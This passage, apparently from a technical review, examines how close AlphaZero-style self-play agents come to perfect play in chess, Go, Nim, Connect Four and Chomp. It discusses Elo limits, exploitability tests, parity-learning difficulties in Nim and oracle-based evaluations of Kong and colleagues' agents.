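| Go | 21 million | At most 2.9 billion | About 10¹⁷⁰ |

In chess, the agent trained on roughly one legal position in 10³⁵. The other two fractions are far smaller.

We can show that Go has an enormous number of legal positions without relying on an estimate. If we colour the board's 361 points like a chessboard and leave every point of the more common colour empty, each of the other 180 points can hold a black stone, a white stone or nothing. Every stone has an empty neighbour, so none is captured and all 3¹⁸⁰ arrangements are legal. These arrangements, about 10⁸⁶ of them, are a tiny part of the total.

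Even among the positions it sees, the agent visits some far more often than others. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted positions in the training games of agents for Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players place marbles and rotate parts of the board. The counts followed Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word frequencies. The frequency of the nth most common position was proportional to 1/nᵅ, with α between about 0.8 and 1. When α is 1, the millionth most common position occurs a millionth as often as the most common one.

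Random play produced nearly the same uneven pattern of visits to positions, so the pattern has little to do with skill. Each turn multiplies the number of possible positions and divides the games among them, which means later positions are each visited less often. Visits were even more uneven when Neumann and Gros had the skilled agents choose moves almost deterministically. The agents then repeated a few games so often that those games accounted for 75% to 90% of all the positions visited.

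Neumann and Gros also used exact values from a solver to measure the value networks' errors on common and rare Connect Four positions. The error generally rose as positions became rarer. Larger networks made smaller errors but showed the same trend. This is surprising because the rarer positions were easier. They tend to come later in the game, and the solver needed far less time for them. Frequency in training seems to have affected the error more than difficulty did.

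How often a position occurs also doesn't show how much it affects the result. In checkers and Oware (awari), games that begin very differently often reach the same endings, so some late positions are among the most common. Beyond a certain size, larger agents for these games became weaker. Neumann and Gros found that these agents had become more accurate on the common late positions but less accurate on early ones, which matter more for the result. They suggest that the unusual distribution of visits to positions is part of the cause. They also cite Ruoss and colleagues, who trained networks on human chess games and got better puzzle results by sampling positions evenly than by sampling them in proportion to how often they occurred.

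### What an Elo rating measures

Elo ratings predict the score between two players from the difference between their ratings. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If A is rated R_A and B is rated R_B, the expected score for A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Suppose A has 1,200 points and B has 1,000. The exponent is −0.5, 10 to that power is 0.316, and A's expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. Zhou and Riis use a constant of 16 for players with at least 20 games. With that constant, A would gain about 4 points for a win and lose about 12 for a loss.

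In Zhou and Riis's system, each new version of the agent starts with 1,000 points and plays all the stored earlier versions. If the ratings keep rising, the new versions are beating the old ones, which is useful evidence of progress. Zhou and Riis warn that the ratings are relative to this pool and can't be compared with ratings from elsewhere. Silver and colleagues included an outside program in each pool and fixed its rating at a published value. This ties the scale to published ratings but adds only one opponent.

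A rating also averages over opponents, which can hide a fatal weakness. An agent might score 90% against each of 20 earlier versions of itself but lose every game to a new opponent that exploits a weakness all the versions share. That agent is clearly not a champion, yet if it plays all 21 opponents equally often, its average score drops only to 86%.

Match results can sometimes show that a player is not a champion, even in an unsolved game. In the 2017 matches, AlphaZero lost five shogi games with one colour and three with the other to Elmo, a shogi program that held a championship title at the time. At least one side can force a draw or better from the start of shogi, and AlphaZero lost with both colours, so it fell short of the theoretical result with at least one of them. The same argument applies to Go, where AlphaZero lost 19 games with one colour and 21 with the other to an earlier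 DeepMind program. AlphaZero was therefore not a champion at either game with the one minute per move it had in those matches.

In chess, the same series of matches gave no such proof, because AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish without a loss. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) reports a longer match, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. A player that loses 6 games in 1,000 has about a 55% chance of not losing any of 100, so the earlier record was weak evidence. The longer match corresponds to a rating difference of only about 52 points. The paper notes that frequent draws compress the Elo scale at this level. Even a perfect player might not be rated far above its opponents if they can usually hold a draw.

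A more direct test for a champion is to keep the agent fixed and train an opponent, through games against it, solely to beat it. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) applies this test to an AlphaZero-style Go agent trained from scratch for the study, and reports that the agent was highly exploitable. The opponent learned to exploit how the agent handled scoring at the end of the game. Other researchers later used trained opponents to beat much stronger Go programs.

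This test can show that an agent is not a champion, but it can't confirm that it is one. If the trained opponent keeps losing, the agent may be a champion, or the training may have missed the agent's weakness. In chess, for example, the method struggled with draws, and the opponent it trained drew about 10% of its games even against a player that moved at random.

### Measuring expertise

To measure expertise, a tester needs an oracle and a set of positions. The usual score is the share of those positions where the agent's move is optimal. An expert scores 100% on any set, but other players' scores depend heavily on which positions the set contains.

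An invented player on the five-heap Nim board shows how far apart the scores can be. It opens by taking the heap of nine, which wins, and plays perfectly whenever that heap is gone. In every other position it plays a losing move if there is one. We can test it on won positions in three ways:

| Positions tested | Optimal moves |
|---|---|
| Its own games when it moves first, against any opponent | 100% |
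| All 3,456 won positions, counted equally | About 10% |
| The worst position a tester can set up | 0% |

This player is a champion, so no opponent can make it fail in a game from the standard start, but a tester who may set up any legal position can make it fail every time.

Real agents can play more accurately in their own games than on positions reached by random legal moves, or less accurately. Kong and colleagues scored a standard AlphaZero-style agent for Connect Four under the fastest-win standard. It matched the oracle on 78.5% of the moves in its own games, but on only 58.9% of the random positions. They also trained agents for Chomp with extra hints from the oracle. On a 10×11 board, such an agent made no mistakes in 60 of its own games and scored 82.9% on the random positions. On a 9×10 board, the scores were 94.8% in its own games and 100% on the random positions.

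The samples of random positions were small. The Connect Four sample had 56 positions, so the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. The perfect score on the 9×10 board came from 34 positions, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%. The reversal may therefore be partly luck, though the larger gap in Connect Four is harder to explain that way.

Averaging over moves can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. The 9×10 Chomp agent was right on almost 95% of the moves in its own games, but only 34 of the 60 games were free of mistakes. One mistake is enough to lose a won game of Chomp, so the number of mistake-free games matters more for judging whether an agent is a champion.

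Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. Zhou and Riis tested their five-heap value network on every position, counting an answer as correct if it was positive for a won position and negative for a lost one. Accuracy reached 90%, but 90% of the positions on that board are won, so a network that called every position a win would do just as well. This accuracy alone doesn't show that the network could tell won positions from lost ones. For larger boards they used 10,000 random positions, which is enough to estimate an average accurately but could easily miss a small group of positions where the network always fails.

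"Random" needs a definition too, because picking every legal position with equal probability gives a different set from playing random moves and stopping at a random point. A weak player will score well on a set if most of its positions are so one-sided that almost any move keeps the result.

### The case for generalisation

An agent may play a position well even if that position has almost no weight in the loss, because changing a neural network to improve its play in one position also changes its play in others, often for the better. AlphaZero must have relied on this to win its match against Stockfish. Chess has 10⁴⁴ legal positions and AlphaZero trained on fewer than three billion, so most of the middlegame positions it met in the match must have been new to it.

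Silver and colleagues tested the breadth of AlphaZero's play with matches that began from the most popular human openings. AlphaZero beat Stockfish from every one, "suggesting that AlphaZero has mastered a wide spectrum of chess play". This is reasonable evidence that its strength doesn't depend on a single opening, but weaker evidence about rare positions, since AlphaZero had discovered these openings itself and played them frequently in training. AlphaZero also won a match that used the starting positions of a computer chess championship, many of which favour one side. Still, a match score measures strength against one opponent, so a bad move that Stockfish failed to punish would not show up in it.

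In Neumann and Gros's Connect Four results, the value error rose gradually as positions became rarer, which suggests that networks generalise, but incompletely. How well they generalise probably depends on the game. An extra queen in chess is usually an advantage wherever the other pieces stand, so a network can apply this to positions it has never seen. In Nim, boards that look almost the same often have different values, so a network can infer much less about a new position from similar ones.

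## What happened when AlphaZero-style agents learned Nim?

In 2017 the logician Harvey Friedman asked whether a computer could work out how to play Nim perfectly without being given the winning strategy. Joe Shipman replied that Nim was "a superb test case" for programs that learn by playing themselves, because correct play depends on the whole board and is very sensitive to small changes. He wanted boards with dozens or hundreds of heaps, too many for a program to search exhaustively, and heap sizes written in some form other than binary. *AI Challenge* (Mossakowski, 2017) quotes both messages, which were posted to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics.

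Zhou and Riis later ran a test of this kind on boards of only five, six and seven heaps. Even at these sizes, their agents got much worse as the boards grew.

### Five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis wrote their own AlphaZero-style program and trained a separate agent for each board. The six-heap board added a heap of 11 to [1, 3, 5, 7, 9], and the seven-heap board also added a heap of 13. The network received the board as a row of symbols, with 1 for each counter still in play, 0 for each counter already taken, and −1 between heaps. The five-heap board takes 29 symbols and the seven-heap board 55.

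Zhou and Riis chose an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries memory from each step to the next. In principle, it can tell whether a row contains an odd number of ones by flipping a stored bit each time it reads a one. The policy and value networks shared an LSTM layer with a hidden size of 128. Zhou and Riis also tried stacking more layers, but this often made training unstable.

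| | 5 heaps | 6 heaps | 7 heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Legal first moves | 25 | 36 | 49 |
| Simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Elo rating during training | Rose quickly | Rose more slowly | Levelled off after about 420 iterations |
| Policy network's first choice | Much better than random | Smaller advantage | Almost the same as random |
| Value network's accuracy | 90% | Just above 60% | Near 50% |
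| Positions that are won | 90% | 92.5% | 93.6% |

The last row comes from counting the positions with a nonzero nim-sum. Zhou and Riis compare the 50% accuracy on seven heaps with random guessing. But if their random test positions were representative of all positions on the board, a network that classified every position as won would have scored about 94%, so the seven-heap network had not even learned that most positions are won.

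This makes sense because the network learned from the agent's own games. When both sides play almost at random, the player to move wins a theoretically won position only about half the time, so an estimate near zero predicts the result reasonably well. The training loss fell on all three boards, so the networks were fitting their targets to some extent, but those targets contained little information about the correct values.

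The agents' ratings looked much better than their accuracies. On seven heaps, the agent's rating rose for hundreds of iterations while its policy network stayed close to random, because it was beating earlier versions of itself that were even worse.

### The first move

On the five-heap board, the only winning first move is to take the whole heap of nine. The policy network assigned this move a probability of 97.9%, and after 10,000 simulations the search estimated its chance of winning at 99.5%.

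The six-heap board has a nim-sum of two, and the player has three winning first moves. The player can take two counters from the heap of three, seven or eleven. The policy network gave taking them from the heap of three a probability of 92.8%. Of the three winning moves, this one also rules out the most positions, since the heap of three can then never hold more than one counter. Zhou and Riis don't discuss this, and it may be a coincidence.

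Even so, the move rules out only half of the board's positions, whereas taking the whole heap of nine on the five-heap board rules out nine tenths. After the agent's preferred opening on six heaps, a first-player champion can face up to 21,312 won positions, compared with 336 on five. Adding the sixth heap makes the expert's task about 12 times larger but this upper limit for the champion more than 60 times larger. The champion's task is therefore unusually small on the five-heap board, which makes the comparison between board sizes harder to interpret.

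The seven-heap board has a nim-sum of 15. The winning first moves are to take three from the heap of nine, seven from the heap of eleven, or eleven from the heap of thirteen. The policy network gave all the legal moves similar probabilities, and the value network rated the resulting positions close to zero. After about 4.2 million simulations, the second and third winning moves had received 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, less than the roughly 2% each would have received from an even split among the 49 moves.

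Zhou and Riis conclude that the search missed all three winning moves, but one of the moves they list is wrong. They track taking seven from the heap of nine, which loses, and report no share for taking three, which wins. The search could have done better on that move, although nothing in the networks' estimates suggests it did. With only 100 simulations spread over 49 moves, the agent's first move would have been close to a guess, and a random guess picks a winning move three times in 49. Even after a lucky guess, the agent would have to find a winning move on every later turn, so it is almost certainly not a champion.

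It is still unknown whether the five-heap agent is a champion. Zhou and Riis write that their agents can reach champion level on very small boards, but they base this on ratings against earlier versions and on the agent's opening move. They don't report a direct test, which would be easy here. After the agent takes the heap of nine, a program could try every reply at every turn and check whether the agent ever loses.

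### A blind spot at [1, 3, 5, 5, 9]

The best-known failure in the paper occurs on the five-heap board, in the position [1, 3, 5, 5, 9]. The two heaps of five cancel, which leaves 1, 3 and 9. The nim-sum of 1 and 3 is 2, so the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, leaving two.

The policy network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight counters instead. This leaves [1, 3, 5, 5, 1], where the pairs of ones and fives cancel, so the opponent wins by taking the heap of three. The value network correctly rated the position after the agent's move at −0.99 for the agent.

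The search still failed to correct the mistake. Zhou and Riis report the share of visits that went to the winning move, and we can convert these shares into numbers of visits:

| Simulations | Share for the winning move | Visits implied |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.56% | 1 |
| 256 | 0.39% | 1 |
| 1,024 | 0.09% | 1 |
| 65,536 | 0.0015% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 0.00021% | About 9 |

This is a blind spot, a position where the agent overlooks the right move even with a large search. Zhou and Riis attribute it to the policy network's overconfidence in the losing move, but the value network must also have misjudged the position after the winning move, [1, 3, 5, 5, 2], which is lost for the opponent. The search had tried that move by its 64th simulation and would have gone back to it if the value network had rated the resulting position better than the alternatives. Since the policy network gave the winning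 move at most 0.2%, the search was then unlikely to try it again.

The position has two counters fewer than the starting board, both missing from the heap of seven. Either the first player took two, or each player took one. Both sequences begin with a mistake, so a champion who moves first will never reach this position. A champion who moves second might reach it, but can get it wrong and still be a champion, because that player started from a lost position. The example proves that the agent is not an expert, even with four million simulations, but leaves open whether it is a champion.

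It also shows how self-play can leave such a gap. An untrained agent chooses its first move almost at random, so it takes two from the heap of seven in about one game in 25. Once it has learned to take the whole heap of nine instead, it seldom sees the position that follows the other move. Most of its experience of that position probably came from early games, when both sides played badly and the results were unreliable.

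Zhou and Riis give another six-heap example, [1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10], where the only winning move is to take all ten counters from the last heap. The four moves that the policy network rated highest all took fewer counters and were losing moves. The value network also misleadingly rated the position after one of them at 0.62 for the agent. After 1,024 simulations, the search had visited the winning move only three times. The move's share of visits rose to 53.7% by 65,536 simulations and 99.1% by 4.2 million. With its normal budget of 60 simulations, the agent would have missed the win in an actual game.

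This position can't occur after the agent's preferred opening either, because that opening reduces the second heap to one, and here the heap still holds three.

### Why parity is hard to learn

Each binary digit of the nim-sum is a parity. The last digit, for example, is the parity of the total number of counters on the board.

Suppose someone tosses 20 coins and asks whether the number of heads is odd. If we see only 19 of the coins, we still have just a 50% chance of being right, so a rule that uses most of the coins is no better than a rule that uses none.

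This is a problem for neural networks because they learn through many small adjustments, each meant to reduce the error a little. Chess has rough rules that a network can learn first and then refine, but parity may have no partly correct rule to start from. Zhou and Riis point out that a partly covered chess or Go board usually still gives some evidence about who is winning, while a partly covered Nim position can be impossible to evaluate.

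Self-play might help because it also produces easier problems. Only a few counters remain near the end of a game, so the network could learn these short parities before longer ones. But this depends on the labels being mostly correct. Zhou and Riis cite their own earlier experiments, in which a network trained with a modest rate of wrong labels did no better than guessing at the parity of moderately long rows of bits.

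Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, uses a simple model to show how small errors accumulate. Suppose the correct answer is a single bit, and each of L steps flips it with probability ε. The chance that the final bit is correct is

(1 + (1 − 2ε)ᴸ) / 2.

With a 1% chance of a flip at each of 50 steps, the final bit is correct about 68% of the time. With a 5% chance at each of 16 steps, the average length of a random game on the seven-heap board, this falls to 59%. The number of examples needed to recover the right answer grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2ε)²ᴸ, where ε is the chance of a flip at each step and L is the number of steps. This expression is about 29 in the second case.

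Riis warns that real games don't follow this model exactly, because a bad move doesn't always change who wins and two mistakes can cancel out. But the model shows why a moderately weak player can produce nearly useless labels in a long game.

Bad estimates can also keep training from getting started. If the policy network gives every move a similar probability and the value network rates every position near zero, the search spreads its visits almost evenly. Those visits become the policy network's next training target, so it learns to keep the probabilities similar. Zhou and Riis observed something close to this on seven heaps.

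### Two control experiments

To find out whether the neural networks were responsible, Zhou and Riis replaced them with lookup tables on the five-heap board and kept the rest of the setup the same. One table stored a probability for every move in each position, and the other stored a value for each position. After searching a position, the program moved that position's entries part of the way towards the new targets.

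After 500 iterations, both tables were about 80% accurate. The policy table was roughly twice as accurate as the policy network, which implies the network was about 40% accurate. The same training loop could therefore produce much better moves when it stored each position separately. Similarly, Järleberg's earlier *Reinforcement Learning on the Combinatorial Game of Nim* found that Q-learning, which estimates how good each move is in each position, converges to optimal play under certain assumptions.

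The value table did no better than the value network. Its accuracy was 80%, below the 90% that comes from calling every position a win. But its entries started at zero, so a position that never came up would count as wrong.

A table can't generalise, because training it on one position has no effect on the others. This makes it a good comparison on the five-heap board, where training can reach most of the 3,840 positions, but much less useful on the seven-heap board, which has 645,120. Zhou and Riis didn't run the tables on six or seven heaps. Their result suggests that the network made learning harder on five heaps, but it doesn't show how much of the failure on seven heaps came from parity and how much from having too few games.

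In the second control, Zhou and Riis kept the network but changed the game. One player could take counters only from the heaps of one, five and nine, and the other only from the heaps of three and seven. Whoever ran out of counters lost, so each player should take one counter at a time to make their supply last as long as possible. The policy network learned to do this within ten training iterations.

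This is good evidence against a serious bug in the program or an unreadable board representation. It is weaker evidence about parity, because the new game is easier in other ways too. The same advice works in every position, so the policy network's output barely has to depend on the board. The first player also starts with 15 counters against the opponent's 10, and can waste four of them and still win.

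The position that Zhou and Riis use to illustrate the agent's skill, [1, 3, 5, 5, 2], is also a poor test. Each player has eight counters, so whoever moves next will lose if the opponent plays correctly. Every move is optimal under the value-keeping standard, and taking one counter only makes the game last longer. A better control would be a game where the right move depends on the position but not on parity.

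### Other explanations for the failure

The most obvious alternative explanation is the amount of training. Zhou and Riis updated the networks using 100 self-play games. If they collected a new batch in each iteration, 500 iterations come to about 50,000 games. With around ten moves per game on five heaps, the agent would see half a million positions, so it would see each distinct position about 130 times on average. On seven heaps, at 16 moves per game, the average falls to just over one. The seven-heap agent therefore had much less opportunity to correct a bad label by seeing the same position again. A low average doesn't make learning impossible, though, since AlphaZero trained on a far smaller fraction of all chess positions and still played well.

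The network was small too. An LSTM layer of this size has roughly 70,000 adjustable weights, compared with tens of millions in the largest chess networks. Zhou and Riis used the same size for every board. They acknowledge that an LSTM is sensitive to the order of the heaps, even though the order doesn't matter in Nim, and that a network designed to ignore it might learn faster, but they leave such designs to future work.

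Zhou and Riis also used an unusually low exploration constant in the search. They took their formula from MuZero, a later DeepMind program, but started the constant at 0.25 instead of 1.25. With 50 to 100 simulations, this gives less-visited moves about a fifth of the bonus they would get in MuZero. The relative difference shrinks in a long search because the formula adds a term that grows with the number of simulations. After four million simulations, the constant plus this term is about 5.6 with their setting and 6.6 with MuZero's. The low constant could have affected training, but it is unlikely to explain why such a long search missed the winning move in [1, 3, 5, 5, 9].

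The paper says it was not intended to prove that AlphaZero-style programs can't master Nim. Its abstract goes further, attributing their difficulty to a "representational bottleneck" and stating that simple adjustments to the settings are not enough. An earlier version by Zhou and Riis put more weight on the uneven training data and wrong labels. The experiments fit that explanation at least as well, but they don't distinguish between the two.

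### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Riis has since studied the representation problem mathematically, in a paper first posted in November 2024 and revised and retitled in 2026. The paper considers networks with a fixed number of layers, however large the board. Each unit switches on when the number of its inputs that are on reaches a threshold, which can't grow with the board either. A small group of inputs is therefore always enough to switch a unit on, so we can describe the unit as a list of such groups. It is on if every input in at least one group is on.

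Replacing every unit with its list turns the whole network into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, again with a fixed number of layers. The number of gates grows only polynomially with the size of the board. Complexity theorists call this class of circuits AC⁰, and they proved in the 1980s that it can't compute parity for inputs of every length.

Riis connects this to Nim using boards with one heap of two and many heaps of one. The winning move on these boards depends on whether the number of heaps of one is odd or even, so a network that always found it would have to compute parity. No network in this model can therefore be an expert on boards of every size.

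The theorem doesn't explain why Zhou and Riis's agents failed. Their LSTM takes one step for each symbol it reads, so the number of steps grows with the board. Riis shows that a network of this general kind can find the nim-sum by adding one heap at a time to a running total. In 2017, John Schulman had suggested feeding the heaps to a recurrent network in this way, in correspondence with Friedman, and had reported preliminary experiments with labelled examples. Zhou and Riis's agents more likely failed because of their training than because the network couldn't represent the rule. Riis now writes that explaining failures in ordinary networks requires separate experiments.

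### Showing the network the previous board

Riis also found a way for a network with a fixed number of layers to choose winning moves without working out the nim-sum from scratch. The network receives two frames, the current board and the board before the opponent's move. If the earlier board had nim-sum zero, the player only needs to cancel the opponent's change to the nim-sum.

For example, [3, 5, 6] has nim-sum zero. Suppose the opponent reduces the five to four. In binary, 101 becomes 100, so the change is one. The player looks for a heap that gets smaller when its last binary digit flips. The four would become five and the six seven, but the three becomes two, so the player moves to [2, 4, 6], which makes the nim-sum zero again. The network has to compare the two boards and test each heap separately, which takes a fixed number of layers.

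A player that knows a winning first move and then follows this rule is a champion when it goes first from a won position. It isn't an expert, because the rule works only if the previous board had nim-sum zero. A counterexample is the blind spot on five heaps, where the starting board had nim-sum nine. Suppose the first player mistakenly takes two from the heap of seven, leaving five. A second player following the rule would cancel this change of two by reducing the heap of three to one, giving [1, 1, 5, 5, 9]. The first player could then take the nine and win.

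Riis tested the method on boards with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, using a million labelled examples. To create each one, a program chose a random won position, made a winning move, and then made a random move for the opponent. The label listed all the winning replies. One network was given only the final board, while the other was also given the board before the opponent's move. Both had two hidden layers with 256 units each and received the heap sizes in binary.

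The network with one board chose a winning move in about 8% of the test positions throughout training. The network with two boards improved as follows:

| Passes through the training data | Winning moves chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% |
| 23 | 53.8% |
| 45 | 87.6% |
| 67 | 98.9% |
| 178 | 99.998% |

After 23 passes, nearly all the network's remaining mistakes were in only the last binary digit of the change the move made. The network had learned the other three digits first. Riis doesn't know why it learned the digits in this order, and reports only one training run for each network.

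The one-board result is the more relevant of the two to Zhou and Riis's agents. The network failed even though all the labels were correct and it didn't have to find any winning moves itself. This kind of failure can therefore occur without wrong labels, at least on a board this large. However, the network was of a different type, and 20 heaps is far more than seven.

In his other experiment, Riis extracts the nim-sum by playing games out to the end. In the simplest version, both simulated players always take one counter. The first player then wins exactly when the number of counters is odd, which gives the last binary digit of the nim-sum. Other playing rules take two, four or eight counters whenever possible, and combining their results with the first gives the other digits. Riis trained a network to imitate all four rules and used it to classify 2,000 positions as won or lost. It classified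 all of them correctly, compared with 76.8% when it used only the simplest rule.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the network's games under two of the four rules gave the correct result only about 74% of the time. The program classified a position as won if any simulated game ended in a win, so many of these errors did not change its answer. Choosing a winning move would require the whole nim-sum.

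In both experiments, Riis supplied the correct moves during training. It is still unknown whether an agent could discover the same methods through self-play. Kong and colleagues found discouraging evidence in Chomp, where giving self-play agents several frames did not on its own lead to perfect play.

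## How close to perfect is play in Connect Four, Chomp and awari?

Nim may be an unusually hard test, because its winning rule depends on parity. Neither Connect Four nor Chomp has a known rule this simple, but a computer can compute the correct moves in both. Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style agents on the two games and checked the agents' moves against an oracle for each game.

### Chomp and Grundy numbers

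Each move in Chomp removes a square and everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the poisoned top-left square loses.

In Chomp, the first player can win on any rectangle with more than one square. The proof is a version of the strategy-stealing argument that Nash used for Hex. Suppose the second player had a winning reply when the first player opened by removing only the bottom-right corner. The first player could have opened with that reply instead and won, because it also removes the corner and so leaves the same position. As in Hex, the proof doesn't identify the winning move.

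To find that move, the Chomp oracle gives each position a Grundy number. This is the smallest whole number, starting from zero, that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away. The poisoned square on its own gets zero, and two squares in a line get one. On a 2×2 board, removing the corner opposite the poisoned square leaves an L of three squares. Both safe moves from the L leave two squares in a line, which have the number one, so the L gets zero. Safe moves from the full board leave either the L, with zero, or two squares in a line, with one, so the full board gets two.

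A position is lost for the player to move exactly when its Grundy number is zero. In Nim the Grundy number is the nim-sum, which anyone can calculate directly. In Chomp the oracle has to work it out from smaller positions.

### Three agents

The standard agent follows AlphaZero's method and sees only the current board. The multi-frame agent, trained only on Chomp, also sees the two previous boards, an idea taken from Riis's work on Nim.

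The third agent learns partly from the oracle. Its training adds a term to the usual loss:

L = L_policy + L_value + λ L_aux,

where λ sets the weight of the added term. That term pulls the policy network towards a target that puts nearly all the probability on the oracle's best moves. If two of fifty legal moves are best, each gets about 49% and the other 48 share about 2%. The search and the value network's targets stay the same.

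Kong and colleagues trained three networks for each agent and board. They scored 60 games that the agents played against themselves, plus a small sample of positions reached by random legal moves:

| Game and agent | Correct moves in own games | Games without a mistake | Correct on sampled positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 58.9% (33 of 56) |
| Connect Four, added loss | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 76.8% (43 of 56) |
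| Chomp 9×10, standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 50.0% (17 of 34) |
| Chomp 9×10, multi-frame | 48.3% | 0 of 60 | 17.6% (6 of 34) |
| Chomp 9×10, added loss | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 100% (34 of 34) |
| Chomp 10×11, standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 40.0% (14 of 35) |
| Chomp 10×11, multi-frame | 46.3% | 0 of 60 | 28.6% (10 of 35) |
| Chomp 10×11, added loss | 100% | 60 of 60 | 82.9% (29 of 35) |

The standard agent scored higher in its own games than on random positions in all three settings, but only the Connect Four gap is too large to be explained by sample size. In Chomp, the agent's true score on random positions could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 66% on the 9×10 board and from 26% to 56% on the 10×11 board. Each range includes the agent's score in its own games, so the samples are too small to confirm a difference.

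Comparing percentages between the two games is also misleading, because the Chomp scores leave out lost positions, while 814 of the 2,165 moves scored in the standard agent's Connect Four games were made from lost positions.

### Slower wins count as mistakes

The Connect Four scores use the fastest-win standard, so an agent can lose marks for a move that still wins.

To see how much this matters, we can rescore the complete game that Kong and colleagues print for the standard agent. The oracle marks eight of its 39 moves as mistakes. Three of the eight, including the slower win and quicker loss described earlier, don't change who should win. The other five do:

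| Move | Player | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Win | Loss |
| 10 | Second | Win | Draw |
| 11 | First | Draw | Loss |
| 14 | Second | Win | Draw |
| 22 | Second | Draw | Loss |

The values are from the point of view of the player who moves. The agent's accuracy in this game rises from 79% to 87% under the value-keeping standard. If the same share of mistakes were harmless in all 60 games, its overall score would rise from 78.5% to about 87%, but one game is not enough to make that estimate reliable.

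In the game printed for the agent with the added loss, the agent played the first 18 moves perfectly, then made three mistakes in the remaining 24. All three changed the theoretical result, so the stricter standard made no difference in this game. The first mistake turned a won position into a lost one.

### The opening move

On both rectangular Chomp boards, the standard agent began all 60 games with a losing move. The first player can always win at Chomp, so the agent is not a champion on either board. Kong and colleagues describe its play as strong but imperfect, which is too favorable given these opening moves.

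In Connect Four, the only winning opening is the centre column. With moves numbered from zero, the standard agent made its first mistake at move 0.87 on average, so it must have opened wrongly in at least eight of the 60 games. This agent therefore isn't a champion either, at least with the settings used in these games. The games varied, so chance must have affected the choice of moves, and it may have caused some of the mistakes.

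The standard agent played the later stages of Chomp much better than the early ones. In the 10×11 game that Kong and colleagues print, the first three moves were mistakes. The second player then had a winning move on each of its next ten turns and played it every time. The easy endings therefore raise the agent's average score.

Early mistakes also produce wrong training labels. Kong and colleagues counted how often a player in a theoretically lost position went on to win. For the standard agent, this happened in 14.4% of lost positions in Connect Four, but in only 3.1% on the 9×10 Chomp board and 4.3% on the 10×11 board.

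These figures leave out the opposite error, losing from a won position. In the standard agent's printed 9×10 game, the first player had a won position on each of its first five turns and still lost. Labelling positions by the game's result would mislabel eight of its 23 positions, including the starting position. Only three of the eight are lost positions that the player went on to win, so the percentages for Chomp probably understate the problem.

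### Learning from the oracle

The added loss helped much more in Chomp than in Connect Four. On the 10×11 board, all 793 of the agent's moves were winning, so its opponent, a copy of itself, never had a won position. On the 9×10 board, the agent erred in 26 games, on average around the 13th move.

In Connect Four, the added loss delayed the first mistake by about four moves, but the longest run of correct moves stayed at about 17. Kong and colleagues call this "near-perfect play" in the abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, but make a more modest claim in the full paper. The abstract's description is hard to reconcile with 60 games that all contained mistakes.

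The oracle supplied the winning moves during training, so even the perfect Chomp games don't show that self-play can discover perfect play. But they are evidence that the network can learn to choose those moves, so the standard agent didn't fail simply because its network was too small.

On the sampled 9×10 positions, the multi-frame agent was correct about a third as often as the standard one. Kong and colleagues point out that a move in Nim changes a single heap, whereas a bite in Chomp can remove a whole block of squares. Comparing recent Chomp boards therefore doesn't reveal a simple change for the player to cancel.

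### How much of Chomp a champion needs

The standard agent did much better on square boards. Kong and colleagues print one game on a 9×9 board and one on a 10×10 board, and the first player made no mistakes in either. It opened by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length. Whenever its opponent then took a bite from one, it took an equal bite from the other. The same strategy wins Nim with two equal heaps. On the 9×9 board, a champion who goes first needs to know the right move in only 73 positions, including the opening one.

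On the 10×11 board, the only winning opening also simplifies the game. It removes 72 of the 110 squares, leaving a border two squares wide along the top and left. The 9×10 board has two winning openings, but they remove only six squares from the bottom row or a 3×3 block from the corner. We can count how many positions remain possible after each winning opening:

| Board | All positions | Positions left after a winning opening |
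|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 48,620 | 82 |
| 10×10 | 184,756 | 101 |
| 9×10 | 92,378 | 90,376 or 90,667 |
| 10×11 | 352,716 | 2,586 |

These counts may explain why the agent with the added loss played its own games perfectly only on the 10×11 board, but was perfect on the sampled positions only on the 9×10 board. On the 10×11 board, it could play perfect games even if it had learned less than 1% of the positions, and random moves often lead to the rest. On the 9×10 board, its games could reach almost any position, which made them harder to play without a mistake but probably prepared the agent better for the sampled positions. Kong and colleagues similarly suggest that perfect play from the start may leave an agent "brittle" in positions that such play never reaches.

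The 10×11 agent may therefore be a champion, but its six mistakes on the sampled positions show that it is not an expert. A program could test whether it is a champion by checking its move in every won position among the 2,586.

The standard agent failed on this board mainly because it never played the one opening that would have reduced the game to a small number of positions. The number of positions a champion must know had little to do with the failure.

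### Other Connect Four agents

Kong and colleagues trained their agents briefly, using 7,000 self-play games for each Chomp network and 14,000 for each Connect Four network, so their results may reflect the short training more than the limits of the method. However, Connect Four agents that other researchers trained for longer still make mistakes.

*Training a Connect Four Agent*, a tutorial for the open-source program AlphaZero.jl, describes an agent trained on 75,000 games. By the value-keeping standard, the agent rarely made mistakes in positions where looking 14 moves ahead was enough to find the right move. It was less reliable in openings and in positions that required longer plans.

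In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained AlphaZero agents on roughly 150 million positions each, about 300 times as many as Kong and colleagues used for each of their Connect Four networks. The agents then played a perfect solver from 406 positions, each four moves into the game. A game counted as a failure if the agent's result was worse than perfect play would have achieved. The agents failed in some games at every search budget tested, up to 512 simulations per move.

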